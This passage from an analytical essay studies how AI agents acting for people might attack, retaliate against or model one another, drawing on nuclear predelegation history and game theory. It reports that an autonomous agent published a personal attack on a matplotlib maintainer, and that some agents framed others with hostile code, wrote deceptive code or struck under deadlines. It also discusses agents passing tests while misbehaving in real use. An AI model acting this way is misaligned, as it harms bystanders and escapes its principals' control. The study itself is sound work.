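Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) that a new technology's influence depends on what one side has compared with the other. Applied to speed, this suggests that little changes if both sides accelerate equally. Altmann and Sauer think almost the opposite, that runaway escalation becomes a danger when both sides have fast autonomous weapons, not when only one does.

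Each could be partly right. For example, Ben's delegate might need ten minutes to lock Ada's out, while Ada's needs five minutes to secure its accounts once it decides to.

| | Attack takes | Securing the accounts takes | Time left to check the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Both ten times faster | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Only defence ten times faster | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 9½ minutes |

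If attack and defence both become ten times faster, their relative speed, which decides who would win, stays the same, and Ada's delegate can still secure its accounts in half the time an attack takes. But the platform's three-minute check is now too slow, so the increase in absolute speed can prevent anyone from finding out that there was no attack. The last row is closer to Horowitz's hopeful case, in which faster detection of a launch gives leaders more time to think.

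Many human checks take as long as they ever did. Someone has to wake up, read the logs and understand them. A board must meet before it can approve anything, a judge must hear the case, and Ada must travel to replace an account key in person.

Keeping a person in the process does not help if that person has no time to disagree. In the first of the Patriot accidents, the system misclassified a British jet as a missile, and a human operator approved the shot. Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Someone with thirty seconds to decide on a strike on Ben's accounts might well approve it without question too.

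### What faster repair changes

In the starting case, a delegate that is struck while holding back ends up 3 worse off than in an even fight. If the whole loss is business missed during a three-day recovery, a one-day repair would cut it to 1 and raise the threshold from 0.40 to 0.67. A one-hour repair would raise the threshold to about 0.98.

Fast communication helps most when delegates can send evidence. If Ben's backup tool causes a suspicious login, his delegate could send a record of it within a second, and Ada's could check it against the platform's own record. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) suggests that AI might also speed up tracing an attack, which can take months or years. But attackers could use AI to imitate someone else.

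Faster repair can also create a reason to attack. Lohn notes that many ways of breaking in stop working after a simple defensive change, which puts pressure on attackers to use them early. If Ada's delegate knows of a flaw that Ben's delegate will fix tonight, it has to exploit the flaw before then or not at all. This pressure is weaker if new flaws are easy to find.

Attackers who can break into a network within minutes don't need to collect passwords beforehand, so there may be fewer alarming preparations in peacetime, but there will also be less warning of an attack. If AI delegates attack more often, Lohn expects that at least one attack is more likely to do more damage than intended.

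### Designs that buy time

A platform could wait ten minutes before acting on any request to suspend another customer, and notify that customer immediately. The target could use the ten minutes to move its money and records, and the platform's staff could use three of them to find out what was happening. Like Schelling's alarm, the delay would remove most of the advantage of surprise. The platform would not have to be a sovereign, since it would need authority only over its own commands.

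Such a delay should apply only to suspending accounts, because delaying their restoration would keep victims locked out for longer. Even then, it gives a real intruder ten more minutes. Delays are hardest to design in Jervis's doubly dangerous world, where the same command can shut out an intruder or disable a rival.

If no platform can slow both sides, each side has to restrain itself. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes circuit breakers that would automatically restrict military AI once a conflict passes a certain intensity. But a side that installs one has no guarantee that its enemy will stop too, so it needs to be able to survive an attack while its own AI is restricted.

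Backups make that possible. In the earlier example where an attack would ruin Ada, restoring S from −30 to 0 would raise her delegate's threshold from 6% back to 40%, so it would no longer strike at every alarm. Horowitz similarly expects that the more confident nuclear powers are that they could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely they are to automate in dangerous ways. He acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet to test this.

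Evidence about AI agents is just as thin. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list feedback loops among the dangers and suggest research on stabilising groups of agents and keeping humans involved. They also expect agents that act without human involvement to have a competitive advantage, which would give principals a reason to remove delays. The experiments described earlier offer only hints, such as GPT-5.2's readiness to strike under a deadline. Repeating Anthropic's server experiment with lockouts that took ten minutes to work would be a good test.

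A delegate can also start with a response it can undo. A short suspension of Ben's account is reversible, but his delegate may take it for the start of an attack. It is safer for Ada's delegate to freeze its own accounts, change its own passwords and switch to a backup while it checks whether the alarm is real, because this gives Ben's delegate no reason to retaliate. If each false alarm interrupted work for ten minutes, Ada would lose about nine minutes a day.

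## Retaliation authorised in advance

Freezing its own accounts protects Ada's delegate but does not punish a real attack. If only Ada can approve retaliation, a rival can attack while she is asleep, or cut off her phone first, and expect to get away with it. *Predelegation* solves this by having the principal authorise retaliation in advance, so the delegate need not ask anyone.

Suppose Ben's delegate is greedy. Peace is worth 10 to it and a successful attack 12, but retaliation would reduce its payoff by 4. If Ada's delegate needs her approval to retaliate and has only a 30% chance of reaching her, attacking is worth 12 − 0.3 × 4 = 10.8, so Ben's delegate attacks. If Ada's delegate could retaliate without asking her and would succeed 90% of the time, attacking would be worth 8.4, and Ben's delegate would hold back. It would also have no reason to cut off Ada's phone, since doing so would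 no longer prevent retaliation.

### Nuclear precedents

In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower began authorising commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first, initially to defend American territory against air attack. The National Security Archive describes the authority to use them against incoming bombers as almost automatic. Later instructions, described in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), were broader. They allowed the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and a few other commands to use nuclear weapons after a major attack if there was no time to consult the president or nobody could reach him. This applied to conventional attacks too, so the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West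 Germany.

Documents cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in force. The Pacific commander's headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day, and the commander passed his authority further down to officers who often lost contact with him.

Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and the public did not learn of them until the early 1980s. But a rival that does not know retaliation has been authorised in advance has no extra reason to hold back.

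The Soviet Union went further towards automation with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If it did not, Perimeter gave launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

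Requiring two signs makes a false trigger much less likely. Suppose Ada is unreachable one night in ten, and a platform error locks her accounts one night in a hundred. If the two are independent, both happen on about one night in a thousand. But one network failure could cause both, so they may not be independent.

It is unclear whether Perimeter could ever have launched without a human. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report conflicting testimony. General Andran Danilevich said the Soviets considered an automatic trigger too dangerous and unreliable and stopped developing it. Several other officials said the Soviets deployed one but would have activated it only in a crisis.

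Two Soviet insiders told Wired magazine that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side, according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This is a good argument for predelegation, though it comes from people with an interest in making the system look sensible.

In Britain, each new prime minister writes a letter to every commander of a nuclear missile submarine, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, explains that only the sitting prime minister knows what the letters contain. An enemy therefore cannot rule out retaliation, even if the letters forbid it. A commander may open the letter only after a long series of checks. Unlike Eisenhower's instructions, the letters can deter an attack because their existence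 is publicly known.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver, who studied nuclear command in the early 1990s, called the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want their weapons always to work when ordered and never to go off otherwise, but most measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve. A lock that needs a code from headquarters prevents an unauthorised launch, but it also prevents an authorised one if headquarters no longer exists. British submarines have no such locks, which Gower attributes to the policy of last resort.

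Ada faces the same dilemma when she decides who must approve retaliation. Suppose each checker fails to approve it after 10% of real attacks and wrongly approves it after 1% of false alarms.

| Who must approve | Real attacks that go unanswered | False alarms that lead to retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 1% |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% |
| Either of two | 1% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |

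Moving from one checker to two improves one column and worsens the other. Requiring two out of three checkers to agree improves both columns compared with a single checker, so the trade-off can be avoided. But these figures assume that the checkers make independent mistakes, and copies of one model probably would not.

### Errors and provocations

A delegate that can retaliate without its principal's approval can also start a fight without it. Suppose Cleo competes with both Ada and Ben. She steals a password from Ben's delegate and uses it to lock Ada's accounts. Ada's delegate retaliates against Ben's, which did nothing wrong and sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. If Ben's delegate has a similar mandate, the two may ruin each other before either principal wakes up, while Cleo loses almost nothing. The agents in Anthropic's server experiment disguised hostile code as another agent's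 work without being told to, so an agent may frame another this way without a person like Cleo planning it.

Biased evidence can do similar damage without any provocation. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that the Soviets built a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. This bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

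The retaliation system can become a target. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some groups of players could hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. If Ben's delegate could switch off Ada's retaliation, the mandate would no longer deter it.

Whether a mandate is worth granting depends on how many attacks it prevents and how many wars it starts by mistake. Suppose it would cut the yearly chance of a real attack from 10% to 2%, and that an attack and a mistaken war would harm Ada equally. She should then grant it only if the yearly chance of a mistaken war is below 8%. If there are 12 innocent lockouts a year and her delegate has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for an attack, that chance is about 11%, so she should not grant the mandate. If her delegate made half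 as many mistakes, the chance would be about 6%, and the mandate would be worth granting.

### Does automation make a threat more believable?

A threat to retaliate may not be credible if retaliating would hurt the side that made it. A machine can make the threat credible because it will retaliate whatever the consequences, unless someone has programmed it to weigh them. In the game of chicken, a driver makes a similar commitment by throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

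Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read that he had explicitly threatened a nuclear response. In the automated version of this threat, an AI system would launch a nuclear weapon as soon as it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The other version was equally explicit but involved no automation. The MPs surveyed read both versions. The table compares the automated threat with the non-automated one.

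| Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower (20% strongly opposed defiance, compared with 11%) |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference (39.1% compared with 38.5%) | About 9 points lower |

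The first experiment included the detail that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The other two left this out, which made them harder tests. Explicit threats, automated or not, worked better than the vague one in all three experiments, so making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it.

The result for the MPs is odd because they were less willing to defy a machine even though they thought it no more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from one. Neither explanation has been tested, and with 117 respondents the true difference could be smaller than it looks.

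These experiments are only indirectly relevant to Ada's problem. Putin's threat protected a conquest, while Ada would be threatening to retaliate for an attack on herself, which is easier to believe. The respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Ben's delegate may have no such proof, and a mandate will not deter it unless it believes the mandate is real.

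In the first experiment, the public also rated an accidental launch 13 points more likely with the automated system, although the MPs saw no clear difference. Fear of accidents may make a rival back down, but as in Schelling's model, a high enough chance of a mistaken attack gives the rival a reason to strike first.

### Locked out at 3 a.m.

At 3 a.m., Ada's delegate finds its main accounts locked. Ben's delegate may be responsible, but so may Cleo or the platform's fraud filter. Ada will wake at 7. The delegate has three options:

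- **Wait.** This costs nothing if the lock is an error. If Ben's delegate is attacking, it will do more harm every hour until Ada wakes and has the platform stop it.
- **Defend reversibly.** The delegate switches to a backup provider and changes its passwords. This costs 4 whatever the cause, and prevents three-quarters of the harm from an attack.
- **Counterattack.** If Ben's delegate is attacking, disabling it stops the harm at once, with damage of 10 to Ada. If it is innocent, this starts a war that costs her 100.

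Let *e* be the chance that Ben's delegate is innocent and *h* the harm per hour from a real attack. Over four hours, the expected losses are 4h(1 − e) for waiting, 4 + h(1 − e) for defending, and 10(1 − e) + 100e for counterattacking. The table shows the best choice in each case, with its expected loss in brackets.

| Harm per hour | 90% chance of error | 50% chance of error | 10% chance of error |
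|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait (0.4) | Wait (2) | Wait (3.6) |
| 10 | Wait (4) | Defend (9) | Defend (13) |
| 50 | Defend (9) | Defend (29) | Counterattack (19) |

Counterattacking is best only when both delay would be very harmful and the delegate is nearly certain who is responsible. Most alarms are false, for the reasons given in the last section, so cases in the right-hand column should be rare unless the delegate has strong evidence.

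Even in the bottom right corner, Ada can change the answer before she goes to bed. If her delegate can wake her within 20 minutes, defending until she answers leads to a loss of about 8, compared with 19 for a counterattack. If her backups prevent 95% of the harm instead of 75%, defending all night leads to a loss of 13. The case for a counterattack therefore depends on her being hard to reach and poorly defended.

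By 3 a.m. deterrence has already failed, so the calculation leaves it out. If a counterattack would only punish Ben's delegate and not stop the harm, Ada's delegate would gain nothing from it that night. Ben's delegate could work this out and attack, expecting no retaliation, so Ada might want to commit her delegate in advance to retaliating.

But delayed retaliation can still deter an attack. British submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire, and they deter because they would survive an attack. Ada could tell her delegate to retaliate only if two days have passed and neither she nor her deputy can be reached. If nine out of ten mistakes came to light in that time, the yearly chance of a mistaken war in the earlier example would fall from 11% to about 1%. The delay works only if her means of retaliation can survive for two days.

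### An agent told not to ask

In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on software called OpenClaw. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and because he had set the task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

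Shambaugh found that the post, about 1,100 words long, appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests that the agent was running by itself. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reading the attack. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator had usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's standing instructions told it not to back down when it was right. They also told it not to be an asshole or leak private information, but said "everything else is fair game".

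Nobody can verify the operator's story. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI.

Fear had little to do with this case, since rejecting a piece of code threatens nobody. If the operator's account is true, a general instruction to deal with problems without help in effect authorised retaliation, though nobody intended it to. Ada could make the same mistake by telling her delegate to "handle" any trouble with Ben.

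### Limits on a mandate

Eisenhower's officials worked on limits that a principal could copy. In *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, Wellerstein (2020) summarises a draft from February 1957 that ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks and allowed only as much force as necessary. Keeping retaliation proportionate in this way need not weaken deterrence. The greedy delegate at the start of this section gains 2 by attacking, so an expected loss of 3 would deter it. Threatening a loss of 50 would not deter that delegate any better and would make any mistake far worse.

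Reversible measures also limit the damage from a mistake. The Atlantic commander had to warn manned forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, according to instructions reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. Ada might let her delegate withhold a payment to Ben, which it could release in the morning, but not delete his records. Publishing an accusation, like deleting records, is hard to undo. MJ Rathbun later apologised, but the attack stayed online, and about a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

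A mandate should also expire. Eisenhower's lasted only until the commander could reach the president or someone acting for him, and the UK Defence Journal reports that the British letters are destroyed unopened when a prime minister leaves office. Ada's could lapse as soon as she answers her phone, and in any case after a month, so that it does not remain in force after the quarrel that prompted it has ended. A delegate might hurry to act before its authority ran out, much as GPT-5.2 became more violent under deadlines in Payne's games. Requiring the delegate to wake Ada before doing anything irreversible would reduce that risk. The 1957 draft required commanders to report to the president immediately after using the weapons, which would be too late to prevent a mistake.

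Someone must also answer for what the delegate does. Eisenhower wanted a senior official to meet his commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the instructions, and he could have dismissed any commander he did not trust. Ada can shut down her delegate, but that does not compensate Ben. Ada is the obvious person to pay him, since she granted the mandate and chose its limits. According to a comment from MJ Rathbun's account, an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. But Rathbun's operator could have written better instructions at the start, and could have switched the agent off at any time in the six days it kept running after the attack.

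Ben can hold Ada liable only if he can find her. Shambaugh could not trace the agent to its operator, and he calls for rules that would identify AI agents, link them to their owners and make operators liable. Such rules would give Ada a reason to keep the mandate narrow, and Ben would know whom to call if a problem arose at night.

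## Whether agents that can model one another fear each other less

Even if Ben knows whom to call at night, his delegate still has to guess what Ada's will do next. People in that position rely on past behaviour and on what the other side tells them. A delegate may be able to do better, because its rival is a program, which it might be able to read, copy or run. *Mutual modelling* covers all these ways in which agents can predict one another's decisions. There is a simple argument that it should make delegates safer:

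1. Delegates fear each other because they are uncertain about each other's intentions.
2. Modelling reduces that uncertainty.
3. Delegates that can model each other will therefore fear each other less.

### Fear without uncertainty

One agent can fear another even when it knows the other's current plans. Ada's delegate could read all the code of Ben's delegate, find no plan to attack, and still have reason to strike before Ben's delegate is next upgraded, as in Fearon's account of preventive war.

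Uncertainty can even prevent an attack. Patell and Guest think that the United States could reassure its rivals more easily if they doubted that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that America is about to get one, and that America would use it against them. Suppose a rival gives each of these three claims an independent 50% chance of being true. It then puts the chance of disaster at 12.5%. If attacking would do it 30 units of harm and the disaster would do it 100, it should attack only when the chance of disaster is above 30%, so it waits. If better intelligence then confirms the first two claims, the chance rises to 50% and the rival attacks, although it has learned nothing new about American intentions.

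### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which agents can model each other perfectly. Each player submits a program that will act for it, and each program can read the other's code. Two programs are in *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest peaceful program holds back if the other program's code is identical to its own, and attacks otherwise. Two copies of it do not attack each other, even in a prisoner's dilemma. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the other attack it.

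A more flexible rule is "hold back if you can prove the other program will hold back towards you, and otherwise strike". The table shows what this *conditional* program earns for Ada's delegate with the payoffs from the starting case.

| Ada's program | Ben's always holds back | Ben's always strikes | Ben's is conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds back | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always strikes | 8 | 3 | 3 |
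| Conditional | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The conditional program does at least as well as the other two in every column. With it, Ada's delegate no longer needs to judge whether an attack is more than 40% likely, because it never holds back while Ben's strikes. The program also deters attacks made for gain. If a successful attack were worth 12 instead of 8, a delegate that always struck would still get only 3 against the conditional program, compared with 10 for holding back.

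War is still possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every pure equilibrium of the original game (one in which nobody chooses at random) remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other. If both programs always strike, neither player gains by changing only its own program. But Ada's delegate would lose nothing by switching to the conditional program, and it would gain if there were any chance that Ben's would hold back. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses the same reasoning to dismiss universal selfishness in a game about sharing.

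### How the programs avoid an endless regress

If Ada's conditional program runs Ben's to see what it will do, Ben's will run Ada's, which will run Ben's again, and neither will ever reach a decision.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, get round this by having each program search for a proof about the other instead of running it. The argument that two such programs keep the peace goes as follows:

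1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs hold back.
2. Each program will find this proof and therefore hold back.
3. So *if* there is a proof that both hold back, it is true that both hold back. The programs can establish this much just by reading each other's code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
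5. The system can therefore prove that both programs hold back, and each program finds the proof.

The two programs can recognise each other even if they are written in different languages, but they need each other's exact code, enough time to search, and a system of logic that proves only true statements. Duclaux and colleagues note that the search is finite but impractical to run, so they work out the results mathematically.

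The same logic can also lead to war. Duclaux and colleagues find that two programs strike each other if both follow a rule that sounds more trusting, "hold back unless you can prove that the other will strike". The five steps work equally well with "strikes" in place of "holds back". Each program strikes only because the other will, like Schelling's householder and burglar. If the trusting program meets the conditional one instead, it holds back and the conditional program strikes it. Duclaux and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma, but neither rule depends on payoffs, so the programs would behave the same way in the first-strike game.

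Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) returns to simulation and adds chance. With a small probability, say 5%, his program holds back without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its decision. When two of these programs meet, each layer of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 layers on average. The last layer always holds back, and every layer above it copies that decision.

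This needs no theorem, but each delegate must be able to run a faithful copy of the other, and the copy must not behave differently because it is being simulated. The program is also slightly exploitable. Against a rival that always strikes, it holds back 5% of the time, which lowers its payoff in the starting case from 3 to 2.85. A program based on proof and one based on simulation can also refrain from striking each other, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

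### Partial views and false selves

Ada is unlikely to show Ben's delegate all her code. Duclaux and colleagues simulated prisoner's dilemmas in which each program receives only a clue about which of eight programs it faces. They varied how much the clue revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity), and how sure a program had to be about its opponent before cooperating.

When programs had to be 80% sure before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that had to be only 50% sure needed a transparency of 0.14 at most, while those that had to be certain needed complete transparency. The exact figures depend on the eight programs, but the need for more transparency when more certainty is required also matters for delegates. In the starting case,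 a delegate should hold back if it is at least 60% sure of peace. If being struck would ruin its principal, it must be about 94% sure. Delegates with the most to lose from a strike therefore need the most transparency from their rivals, and a small amount that is enough for a well-defended delegate to hold back may make no difference to a vulnerable one.

A delegate that sees only part of another may also be deceived. Suppose Ben could swap his delegate for one that looks the same to Ada's delegate but strikes when it matters. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can always do this, the possible outcomes are the same as if neither program could read the other. Peace is still possible in the assurance game, but it again depends on how likely each side thinks an attack is. Testing a delegate from outside has the same weakness, because a delegate that can tell a test from a real crisis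 can behave well only in the test.

### How well language models read one another

Proofs about real software are usually infeasible, and other methods of analysis have also done badly. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code, but the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models offer a rougher method. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes using them as "approximate interpreters" of one another's policies.

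In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They showed the models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models can probably read code better.

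An ability to read rivals can be more dangerous than none if it is accurate enough to act on but still often wrong. Suppose a fifth of delegates intend to attack. If Ada's delegate can't tell which ones, it sees a 20% chance of attack and holds back in the starting case. Now suppose it can read its rivals, and correctly identifies 88% of attackers and 88% of peaceful delegates. When it concludes that a rival will attack, it has about a 65% chance of being right, which is high enough for it to strike. About 35% of its strikes then hit delegates that meant no harm. At 99% accuracy, that share drops to 4%.

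Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents had instructions to avoid deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some simply to earn as much as possible. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' code. They were also the only ones that often wrote code that seemed designed to mislead. But these tactics did not earn them much more than their opponents, partly because the cooperative agents usually wrote defences. The results are encouraging, but another language model classified the tactics and may have misjudged some of them. The agents could also recover from a bad round, whereas a delegate that falls for a feint may lose everything.

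Glass tested strategies written in plain English. In each encounter, Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided whether one player would split a sum of money with the other or keep it all. One strategy was to share with any player who would share in return. When both players follow this rule, sharing and not sharing are equally consistent with it, and Claude chose sharing. This strategy ranked first of nine, and always taking the money ranked last. Two other models judged the same 81 encounters, and each agreed with Claude on at least 78. But delegates under anarchy would have no neutral referee like Claude, which made every decision and carried out the strategies as written, so that no player could break its word.

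### What reading exposes

An agent that can read a rival closely enough to learn its intentions may also learn how to disable it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this trade-off for states in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms control agreement needs inspections thorough enough to show compliance, but such inspections may also reveal a country's vulnerabilities. Coe and Vaynman find that this problem obstructed arms control in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War.

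Suppose each delegate has backups that raise its threshold for striking to a 67% chance of being attacked, and each puts that chance at 50%. Both hold back. They then agree to inspect each other's systems, and what they learn lowers their estimates to 20%. But each also learns where the other keeps its backups. A victim would now be left with 0 instead of 2, and a first strike would be worth 9.5 instead of 8. The threshold falls to 14%, so both should strike, although each now thinks the other is much less likely to attack. Similarly, the students in Abbink's rocket game were more peaceful when they could not see who was ahead.

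Reading a rival can also reveal that it is greedy. If Ada's delegate learns only that Ben's delegate would like a successful attack, it has more reason to strike first. If it also learns that Ben's delegate won't attack anyone who would retaliate, it has less to fear.

A greedy delegate can also benefit from reading its rival. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, a program that cooperates with other conditional programs but exploits any program that cooperates with everyone. Ada's delegate would therefore be in danger if a rival of this kind could see that it never strikes. GPT-5.2's opponents in Payne's tournament exploited its restraint in much the same way. Being readable is safer for a delegate if its rivals can see that it will defend itself.

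### Racing to commit

An agent that others can model may also gain by committing first. Suppose Ada's and Ben's delegates are in a game of chicken, and Ada's irrevocably commits to attack. If Ben's reads this before choosing, it does better by giving way, and Ada's gets its best outcome. Ben's delegate could gain in the same way, so each has a reason to commit before it has studied the other or thought the matter through. In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this a "commitment race". If both delegates commit to attack, they fight, which is the worst outcome for both.

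Ben's delegate might protect itself by refusing to read Ada's code, since a threat it never sees cannot change its choice. But then it would also miss a sincere offer of peace.

The race to commit is harmless in the assurance game, where the best commitment is to hold back. It becomes dangerous when there is something to divide. Programs that read each other can sustain almost any division that leaves each side at least what it could secure alone. So Ada's program might hold back only if Ben's gives up 80% of the computing time, while Ben's sets the same condition for Ada's. They then fight even though each can read the other perfectly. Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks of groups of AI agents.

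Principles can clash in the same way. One of Glass's strategies did not share with players who were generous to selfish players. Another did not share with anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player. Both would cooperate with many other players, but they took from each other because each had correctly read the other's rule.

### Copies of one model

If Ada and Ben use the same AI model, each delegate can predict the other by working out what it would do itself. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) models this using the probability *b* that if one agent changes its choice, the other makes the same change. Suppose both delegates are about to strike, which would give each a payoff of 3. Holding back instead would give Ada's delegate 10 if Ben's also held back and 0 if it didn't, so holding back is better if *b* is above 0.3. In the paper's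 prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 0.5.

This reasoning is controversial because Ada's delegate does not *cause* Ben's to hold back. Evidential decision theorists think an agent should still count the match as a reason to hold back, but causal decision theorists disagree. Language models also differ in how they respond to similarity. Kundu and colleagues gave nine of them a prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was. Six always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the shift to cooperation happening by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

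Gemini and Claude also responded to the score even when the researchers told them it came from coin tosses or dice. A greedy delegate might therefore get a rival to lower its defenses by falsely claiming to be similar to it. In the stag hunt, which is closer to the situation of two delegates that fear each other, the score mattered mainly when it was low.

Copies can also have reason to fear each other because they share the same faults. A delegate that would strike on a weak warning has good reason to think its copy would too. Two copies of GPT-5 in Chupilkin's first-strike game, for example, would have been right to expect each other to strike. Copies can also misunderstand each other, because they can have different instructions and see different evidence, as they did in Anthropic's server experiment.

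Copies that see the same misleading evidence pose a different danger, because they make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 delegates each have a 1% chance per day of mistaking some event for an attack. If their errors are independent, about ten of them strike by mistake each day, and the rest can help repair the damage. If they are all copies reading the same faulty feed, all 1,000 strike at once on an average of one day in 100, and none strike on the other days. With just two delegates, sharing errors lowers the chance that at least one strikes by mistake on a given day from about 2% to 1%, but raises the chance that both do from 0.01% to 1%.

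### When modelling calms and when it provokes

Modelling prevents attacks if it leaves each delegate's estimate of the chance of being attacked below its threshold for striking. This is most likely when both sides can read the rules that will actually govern the other's choice, those rules reward restraint, and neither side learns how to disable the other. Good backups help because a delegate that can survive an attack risks less by letting a rival inspect it.

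Modelling is most likely to provoke an attack when only one agent can model the other, or when an agent learns more about its rival's weaknesses than about its rival's plans. It is also dangerous when the agents have a real dispute and the first to commit can dictate terms.

Ada and Ben could limit what they expose by giving both programs to a machine that neither of them controls. It would work out how each program would treat the other and report only whether both would hold back. Hammond and colleagues suggest research on monitoring that preserves privacy in this way. The machine would also have to run the programs itself or prevent changes to them, since Ben could otherwise replace his after seeing the report. Even then, the report would apply only until the next upgrade, and both Ada and Ben would have to trust whoever built the machine.

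## Balance of power and alliances among many agents

Even if two AI agents could prove to each other that they would not attack, a third might still attack one of them or join one against the other. With three or more agents, each must guess whether the others will attack and whose side they will take.

Suppose an attack succeeds whenever the attackers' total strength exceeds the defenders'. Cleo's delegate has a strength of 5, Ada's 4 and Ben's 3, so Cleo's can defeat either of the others alone but not both together. If Cleo's delegate threatens Ada's, Ben's can *balance* by joining Ada's, which makes the sides 7 against 5. Ben's can instead *bandwagon* by joining Cleo's for a possible share of the winnings. Or it can *pass the buck* by staying out and leaving Ada's delegate to try to stop Cleo's or at least weaken it.

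In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz expected weaker states to balance against the stronger side, because that is the side that threatens them. If Ben's delegate helps Cleo's defeat Ada's, it then faces Cleo's alone, and Cleo's may have taken over Ada's computing power. Bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side, makes more sense when no available coalition could win or when help would arrive too late. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats, not simply against strength. This would explain why so many countries sided with the United States in the Cold War even though its coalition was already stronger.

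Passing the buck is tempting because a coalition that stops an aggressor also protects those who stayed out of it.

### The three-way duel

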